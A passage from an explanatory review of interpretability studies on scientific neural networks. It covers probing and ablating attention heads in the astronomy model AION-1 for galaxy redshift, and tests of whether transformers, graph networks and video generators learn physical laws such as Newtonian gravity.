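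| Most compact fifth | 0.815 | 0.906 | 0.671 | 0.540 |
| Middle fifth | 0.880 | 0.922 | 0.561 | 0.758 |
| Most extended fifth | 0.835 | 0.934 | 0.309 | 0.793 |

The blob worsens predictions most for extended galaxies, and the blur worsens them most for compact ones, as we would expect if the predictions depend on how extended a galaxy looks. The blur result is more convincing. The blob's effect could come from removing spiral arms and other details, which extended galaxies have more of, but blurring also removes detail and it affects predictions for extended galaxies least.

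To find where this information is, Zhang and colleagues fitted probes to each attention head in block 1. Each block has 12 heads, which run in parallel and each output 64 numbers per patch. The probe on head 1 predicted spatial extent best, with an R² of 0.767, compared with 0.643 for the next best head. Head 1 also appeared to measure size, because patches inside the galaxy attended mostly to the bright patches, and the head's output along its main direction varied with distance from the centre of the image.

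But setting Head 1's output to zero changed the R² for redshift by less than 0.002 in every group from compact to extended. Because zeroing can create unnatural activations, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the head's output with that from a galaxy at almost the same redshift but of very different extent. The predictions still changed by less than 0.001 on average.

These results are consistent because the other heads carry the same information. A probe on the other 11 heads predicted spatial extent with an R² of 0.771, as well as a probe on Head 1 alone. A probe on all 12 heads reached 0.891.

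Zhang and colleagues next applied LEACE, the erasure method described earlier, to the whole output of block 1. The probe's R² for spatial extent fell from 0.903 to zero. After the attention step of block 2, it returned to 0.909, almost the same as without erasure. LEACE had only prevented a linear probe from reading extent from the average over all patches. Each patch kept most of its activations, so the next block could still compute where the galaxy's light ended. The experiment doesn't show whether block 2 rebuilt the old representation or formed a different one.

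Erasing spatial extent still had an effect at the end of the encoder, where a redshift probe scored 0.865 instead of 0.918. Erasing a direction fitted to shuffled labels gave 0.908. Zhang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the network uses spatial extent. It is weaker evidence than the altered images, because nearby galaxies tend to look larger, so erasing extent also directly removes some information about redshift. The shuffled labels can't control for this because they have no connection with redshift.

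### The head that matters most

Zhang and colleagues found a more important head, Head 3, by removing each of block 1's heads in turn and measuring the effect on the redshift predictions. Here is Head 3 beside Head 1.

| | Head 1 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² for spatial extent | 0.767 | 0.448 |
| Probe R² for redshift | 0.697 | 0.570 |
| Probe R² for dust | 0.193 | 0.264 |
| Loss in redshift R² when removed, all galaxies | 0.0005 | 0.052 |
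| Loss in redshift R² when removed, dustiest fifth | 0.002 | 0.108 |

The readout depends on Head 3, but someone choosing a head by its probe scores would have picked Head 1. Head 3 ranked last of the twelve heads for spatial extent and sixth for redshift. It ranked first for dust, but with a low score.

Removing Head 3 took away most of the gain from images. Zhang and colleagues then kept Head 3 and replaced the outputs of the other 11 heads in block 1 with their averages, so that only Head 3 responded to the galaxy. R² was 0.928, close to the full model's 0.931.

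| Galaxies | Photometry only | With image | Only Head 3 active in block 1 | Head 3 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least dusty fifth | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.947 | 0.907 |
| Second fifth | 0.914 | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.930 |
| Middle fifth | 0.874 | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.894 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.806 | 0.913 | 0.912 | 0.850 |
| Dustiest fifth | 0.774 | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.754 |

The table gives only weak support for calling Head 3 a dust head. Removing it hurts performance most in the dustiest galaxies, but the image also helps a lot there. The loss is more than 100% of the gain from images in both the dustiest and the least dusty fifths, and between about 60% and 70% in the others, so it doesn't rise steadily with dust as a share of that gain. The head seems to matter for using the image in general.

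The size of the effect also depends on the method. Replacing Head 3's output with its average instead of zero lowered R² by 0.099, to 0.832, which is well below the R² for photometry alone. Part of the loss may therefore occur because the readout was trained with Head 3 intact, rather than because information is missing. Retraining the readout with Head 3 removed would help separate these two causes. Zhang and colleagues retrained readouts on other splits of the data, but with AION-1 intact. When they repeated the ablations, Head 3 again had the largest effect.

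### Predictions squeezed towards the average

Removing Head 3 also changes the kind of error the model makes. Redshift estimates are often too high for nearby galaxies and too low for distant ones. This is called attenuation bias (unrelated to attenuation by dust). In *Deep Learning Improves Photometric Redshifts in All Regions of Color Space*, Moran, Andrews and colleagues (2025) grouped about 500,000 galaxies by colour and found much less of this bias in methods that use images than in those that use only photometry. They suggest that networks weight the information in individual pixels better than is possible when only total brightness is used.

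Zhang and colleagues measured the bias in the dustiest fifth of galaxies by fitting a line to predicted against true redshift. A slope of 1 means no bias. With a slope of 0.8, a galaxy whose redshift is 0.10 above the average typically gets a prediction 0.08 above the average prediction. The slope was 0.806 with photometry alone, 0.867 with photometry and the image, and 0.710 with both inputs but without Head 3.

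The scatter around the line was 0.039 without Head 3, slightly less than the 0.042 for photometry alone. But the predictions were also squeezed together, which shrinks their scatter without making them more precise. Stretching them back to a slope of 0.806 would raise the scatter to about 0.044.

### Four guesses about what Head 3 computes

In Head 3, about 25% of the attention from image patches goes to the nine photometry values, compared with 0.4% in Head 1. Head 3 evidently combines image and photometry information. To find out what for, Zhang and colleagues tested four families of operations that an astronomer might expect.

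| Candidate operation | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding a physical quantity, such as dust or stellar mass | Probes read the quantity especially well from Head 3 | Third of twelve for mass; first for dust, but with an R² of only 0.264 |
| Correcting for Milky Way dust, or tracking a sharp step in galaxy spectra | Output varies with Milky Way dust; attention moves from the green band to the red as redshift rises | Correlation with Milky Way dust of −0.03; no such move |
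| Mapping colour or brightness across the galaxy | Output follows these maps; the effect comes from patches covering the galaxy | Average correlations of at most 0.13; the brightest quarter of patches accounts for 2% of the effect |
| Correcting mismatches between photometry and image | Removing the head costs more where the mismatch is larger | The cost falls from 0.066 to 0.031 as the mismatch grows |

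The step in the second row is the 4000 ångström break, where a galaxy's spectrum drops towards shorter wavelengths. The break appears at longer wavelengths as redshift increases, so astronomers have long used it to estimate distance.

The evidence against the first candidate is strongest for dust. A small nonlinear probe raised the R² for dust from 0.264 to 0.397, below the 0.589 that a linear probe reached at the end of the encoder. Zhang and colleagues then erased the linear dust information from Head 3's output, and the redshift predictions got no worse than after erasing a direction fitted to shuffled labels. Erasing information about how the image changes the prediction did lower R², so the method can detect information that the predictions depend on. The readout depends on Head 3, but apparently not on the dust information that probes find there.

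The other tests are less conclusive. Most of these galaxies lie behind very little Milky Way dust, so correcting for it would hardly change their brightness. The measure of mismatch used a fairly inaccurate probe to estimate brightness from the image patches, so it partly measured the probe's errors. Colour maps may also be hard for any head to produce. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* reports that AION-1 converts each patch into one of 4,375 codes, but effectively uses only 28 for patches containing the galaxy, and these mainly rank patches by brightness.

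Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that didn't assume any particular operation. They added Head 3's output to the final activations from photometry alone and fitted a new redshift probe. If the head's output contained the information that the image adds, this probe should have done nearly as well as one fitted to the activations with the image. It closed only 5% of the gap between using photometry alone and including the image, or 10% when they kept the patches separate.

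One possible explanation is that Head 3 helps later blocks interpret the patches correctly by mixing photometry into them, without its own output containing much new information about redshift. This is consistent with the test in which only Head 3 was active, because the original patches still passed through block 1 and reached the later blocks. It is also consistent with Head 3's effect depending on many patches together. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

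To find where later blocks might use Head 3's output, Zhang and colleagues used gradients to estimate the importance of all 144 heads in the encoder, then removed the five most promising ones outside block 1. None of these removals lowered R² over all galaxies by more than 0.005. Cutting the connection from Head 3 to any one of the later heads tested reproduced at most 7% of the effect of removing Head 3. Holding four of the five heads at their normal outputs while removing Head 3 prevented only 3% of the damage in the dustiest galaxies. These tests didn't cover the small networks in each block or many weak connections acting at once, so the effect could still pass through either.

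Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusions to one model, one task and one dataset, and to the operations they thought to test. They leave open whether Head 3 computes something that matches no operation astronomers know, or something familiar in a form that current methods can't recover. They argue that telling these apart will require a method that extracts the function itself, in a form an astronomer can evaluate, instead of testing one guess after another.

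## Does encoding the variables mean encoding the law?

A network can encode two physical quantities accurately and still relate them by the wrong rule. Suppose the force on a planet at distance r from its star is 1/r², in suitable units, and every planet in the training data is between 0.9 and 1.1 from its star. A network could learn the straight line F = 3 − 2r instead.

| Distance | True force | Straight line |
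|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | −1.00 |

Between 0.9 and 1.1 the line is off by at most about 3%, so testing on new planets from the same range would hardly reveal the mistake. At a distance of 2 the line gives a negative force, as if the star pushed the planet away. Probes for distance and force could both work well, but the angle between their directions wouldn't reveal the rule relating the two.

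To find out whether a network has learned a law, researchers have to test it outside the range of its training data or change something that was constant during training. If every star in the training data had the same mass, a rule that ignores the star's mass would work perfectly on that data. It would fail for a star four times as heavy, because a planet in a circular orbit of the same size should move twice as fast. Researchers can also give the network a new task that depends on the same law.

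### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and turned each into a sequence of 1,000 positions of its planets and sun. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position, and its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

They then applied what they call an inductive-bias probe. Unlike the probes discussed so far, it further trains the network itself, using a few examples of a new task. Many functions can fit so few examples, so the one the network learns shows which assumptions it started with. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to learn functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

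In one of their simpler systems, a marker moves along a line of five positions. Starting from position 1, the moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label, trained the network on a few labelled sequences, and repeated this with new labels. A network that keeps track of position should always give those two sequences the same label.

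After training on sequences of moves, every network's top prediction for the next move was always legal. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating equivalent sequences alike, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.27. The trained LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78. On the board game Othello, the transformer scored about 0.70 with or without training on games.

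In another Othello experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained the networks further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves, which suggests that the networks had instead encoded enough of the board for their original task.

For the planets, the researchers made 100 small datasets, each based on a different linear function of the masses, positions and velocities. They compared the network with an "oracle", a predictor that received these quantities directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for very similar ones.

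### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict gravitational forces. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment, they used 10,000 solar systems to train it to predict the strength of the force. For each of five samples of solar systems, they then used symbolic regression, which searches combinations of mathematical operations for a short formula that fits the data. In the formulas, r is distance and m₁ and m₂ are the two masses.

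| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law for every sample.

The results show that the predicted forces aren't Newtonian, but not that the network contains five definite laws. Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which may take the formulas too literally. Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when no short formula fits well. Formulas 2, 3 and 5 don't include distance, and their values lie between 0.54 and 1, whereas gravity falls a hundredfold when the distance grows tenfold.

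The recorded positions may also contain very little information about a planet's mass, because that mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. This is a problem because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass. The oracle avoided it by receiving the masses directly. The problem matters less within our solar system, because a planet's mass stays fixed along its orbit and only rescales the force on it. Kneifl and colleagues point out a similar limit for video, where no probe can recover a ball's momentum if nothing in the video reveals its mass.

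The network also received coordinates instead of pictures. The result is still relevant to image networks, since many of them are transformers that learn by predicting missing parts of their data. Image networks must also find the objects in the pixels.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to the format of those coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of 768 initially random numbers. Neighbouring bins therefore started out no more similar than distant ones, and the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

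The network learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the lists in the trained network and recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances or divide by their squares. Most image networks avoid this problem because they take in pixel values as ordinary numbers, though AION-1 converts its image patches into codes.

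Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on coordinates entered as ordinary numbers. They added small random errors to the inputs to teach the networks to recover from their own mistakes. These networks predicted orbits well, but which variables the probes could decode best depended on how many past positions each network received.

| Past positions | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
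|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the activations describe the whole orbit as an ellipse, as Kepler did. With two, they describe the force at each moment, as Newton did. The reason is visible in the standard approximation for a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² × acceleration.

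Suppose a planet moves at speed 1 on a circular orbit of radius 1, with Δt = 0.2. Its previous position is (0.980, −0.199), its current position is (1, 0), and its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Without the acceleration, it would give (1.020, 0.199), which lies on a straight line through the first two positions. A network that receives a long history of positions can continue the curve, but one that receives only two must compute something equivalent to the acceleration. As with SciNet, the researchers chose a constraint that favours this answer.

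This reply explains a good deal, but the evidence for "Newtonian" networks comes from linear probes, which show that force can be decoded from the network but not whether the network uses it. All the simulated planets also orbited a sun of the same mass, so the networks could not learn how the law depends on the sun's mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope better with situations unlike its training data, and changing the sun's mass would be a simple first test. Within the training conditions, the networks with longer histories predicted more accurately.

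### Newton's law from a graph network

A network can yield Newton's law if its design already contains much of the physics. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of NASA data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. A graph network represents objects as points and their interactions as links. This one learned to predict each body's acceleration.

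| Physics built into the network | How the researchers built it in |
|---|---|
| Bodies act on each other in pairs | Every pair of bodies has a link |
| Forces are equal and opposite | The network computes one force per pair and reverses it for the other body |
| Forces add up | The network sums the forces on each body |
| Acceleration is force divided by mass | It divides the sum by one adjustable number per body |
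| Absolute position doesn't matter | It receives only the displacements between bodies |
| Orientation doesn't matter | Training rotates the whole system at random |

The network had to learn only how the force depends on displacement and a number for each body that serves as its mass. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had already pointed out this match between the parts of a graph network and the forces of classical mechanics.

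Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the part of the network that computes forces. They allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, supplied the distance as an extra input, and favoured short formulas. Newton's law scored highest out of more than 100 million candidates.

The formula predicted orbits better than the network it came from. When the researchers replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The masses of some bodies, such as Venus, were hard to recover because those bodies barely affect any others. Planets' masses are a problem in the study by Vafa and colleagues for the same reason.

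Lemos and colleagues say that their success depended on building in Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. Their result is therefore consistent with the failure of the general-purpose transformer. It shows that researchers can extract a law when one part of the network corresponds to the missing term. For an unknown law, they would have to guess the right structure first.

### Video generators beyond their training range

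The studies of orbits used coordinates or displacements, but Kang, Yue and colleagues (*How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, 2024) ran a similar test with pictures. They trained video generators from scratch on simulated clips of simple motion, such as a ball rolling at constant speed or two balls colliding. Each generator received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the velocity, and had to produce the rest. The researchers then measured the balls' velocities in the generated video.

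The table shows the average velocity error for the ball moving at constant speed. "Outside" means the ball's speed or size was outside the training range. Measuring velocities in the real clips already gives an error of 0.010, so no generator could be expected to do better. Some of the figures come from *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025), which lists the results of Kang and colleagues in more detail.

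| Training clips | Small generator, inside | Small generator, outside | Large generator, inside | Large generator, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.022 | 0.435 | 0.015 | 0.378 |
| 300,000 | 0.018 | 0.293 | 0.014 | 0.385 |
| 3 million | 0.015 | 0.288 | 0.012 | 0.427 |

The large generator is nearly perfect inside the range, but its error is about 35 times as large outside it, even though the law is simply that the ball keeps its velocity. Kang and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data don't solve the problem. With more clips, the small generator's error outside the range fell by about a third, but it was still 19 times the error inside.

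The mistakes suggest that the generators imitate similar training clips. A generator trained on clips of fast balls, plus mirrored copies that showed them moving the other way, could make a slow ball turn round partway through. In another experiment, a generator trained on red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a ball. Kang and colleagues concluded from such conflicts between attributes that the generators match colour first, then size, then velocity, then shape.

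Models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues made scenes from a red ball and four of eight other types of object, and kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. The share of test videos that looked physically wrong fell from 67% after training on 6 combinations to 10% after training on 60. The number of training clips also grew tenfold, so the improvement could come from the variety, the quantity or both.

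A generator has to draw the motion as well as predict it, which makes its failures harder to interpret. A very large or fast ball produces frames unlike any in the training data, so the generator may misestimate the velocity or draw the ball in the wrong place even if it has learned the right rule. Kang and colleagues ruled out one possible cause by checking that the separate network that compresses the videos can reproduce the clips accurately. However, a drawing error would not easily explain the ball that reverses direction.

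Later work has done better. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* reports that a program-based method, trained on only 10 or 100 clips, had lower errors outside the training range than all the generators. As with the graph network, the form of the solution helps, because a program that adds the velocity to the position works at any speed. *Learning to Generate Rigid Body Interactions with Video Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a generator trained on colliding objects also produced plausible videos of hands moving objects. However, a video can look plausible even if its velocities are wrong, and the underlying generator had probably already been trained on many videos of hands.

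Captions are a further confounder in tests of large video generators that work from them. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated video only because the caption says it does. *PhyWorldBench*, a benchmark for these generators, includes captions that describe physically impossible events. Following them would show that a generator isn't limited to familiar motion, but the caption again supplies the outcome. A stricter test would describe only the changed condition, such as weaker gravity, and measure whether the motion changes by the right amount. *World Models*, a 2026 survey, concludes that current generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but don't enforce physical laws.

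### Equations for stellar mass

Symbolic regression can also start from the activations of a network trained without physical labels. Bowles (2026), in *Conditional latent factorisation for equation discovery*, did this with a self-supervised network trained on galaxy spectra, to find equations that predict stellar mass.

Bowles first transformed the network's activations for each galaxy to suppress information about redshift, then searched for equations that combine redshift with the transformed activations. Otherwise the same activations would reflect both distance and the galaxy's own properties, so an equation could depend on redshift without including it as a variable. The form of the resulting equations agrees with theoretical expectations. The equations use a combination of activations that follows a galaxy's position on the colour–magnitude diagram, a standard plot of colour against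 brightness, and separates red galaxies from blue ones.

Bowles also suppressed information about each spectrum's normalisation factor, which is related to the galaxy's apparent brightness and is used to rescale the spectrum before it enters the network. Comparing the two sets of equations suggested that properties associated with the survey's brightness limit "contribute substantially" to the prediction of mass. So an equation can depend partly on which galaxies the telescope could detect, even if it is short, easy to interpret and consistent with theory.

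The comparison can't fully separate the survey's effect from the physics. Apparent brightness and redshift together determine a galaxy's luminosity, so suppressing both may also remove real information about mass. The masses are also estimates, so an equation may partly reproduce the method used to estimate them. Testing the same equation on a deeper survey, which includes fainter galaxies at each distance, would show how much the equation depends on which galaxies the original survey selected.

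### What counts as knowing a law?

Some researchers hold that only a compact rule counts as physical knowledge. Liu and colleagues call prediction necessary but not sufficient, because a network can predict well by fitting curves to past data. Lemos and colleagues argue for a formula on practical grounds, because people can understand it, combine it with existing theory and apply it far from the original data. Newton's law, learned from the solar system, also describes stars orbiting in a galaxy, while their network is reliable only on inputs like its training data.

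On another view, an encoding spread over many activations and suited to particular tasks is also knowledge if it predicts well. Kepler's ellipses were a major discovery long before anyone could explain them with forces. Even Newton's law gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. Some relationships may have no short exact form. A short equation for stellar mass, for example, has to leave out some effects of dust and of the stars' ages and composition. V-JEPA 2's description of motion, spread over dozens of dimensions, could be useful in the same way.

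The disagreement is partly about what "knowledge" means, which no experiment can settle. But the two views also lead to different predictions. If compact laws matter as much as their defenders say, networks that contain one should need fewer examples for new tasks and keep their accuracy when conditions change. Different samples should also yield the same formula, as they did for the oracle. There is some evidence for the first prediction. In Othello, the networks that did better on the inductive-bias probe also did better on new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which colour had more pieces.

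The other view would gain support if a network stayed accurate under new conditions while the best short formula extracted from it did not, or if different parts of a network handled different situations and together covered new ones. Accuracy inside the training range isn't enough, because a network that copies the nearest training case can also predict well there. How the error grows outside that range matters more. For a galaxy network, researchers could leave all galaxies above a certain mass out of both the network's training and the probe's, then check whether predictions above that limit still follow the true masses or level off near the mass of the heaviest training galaxies.
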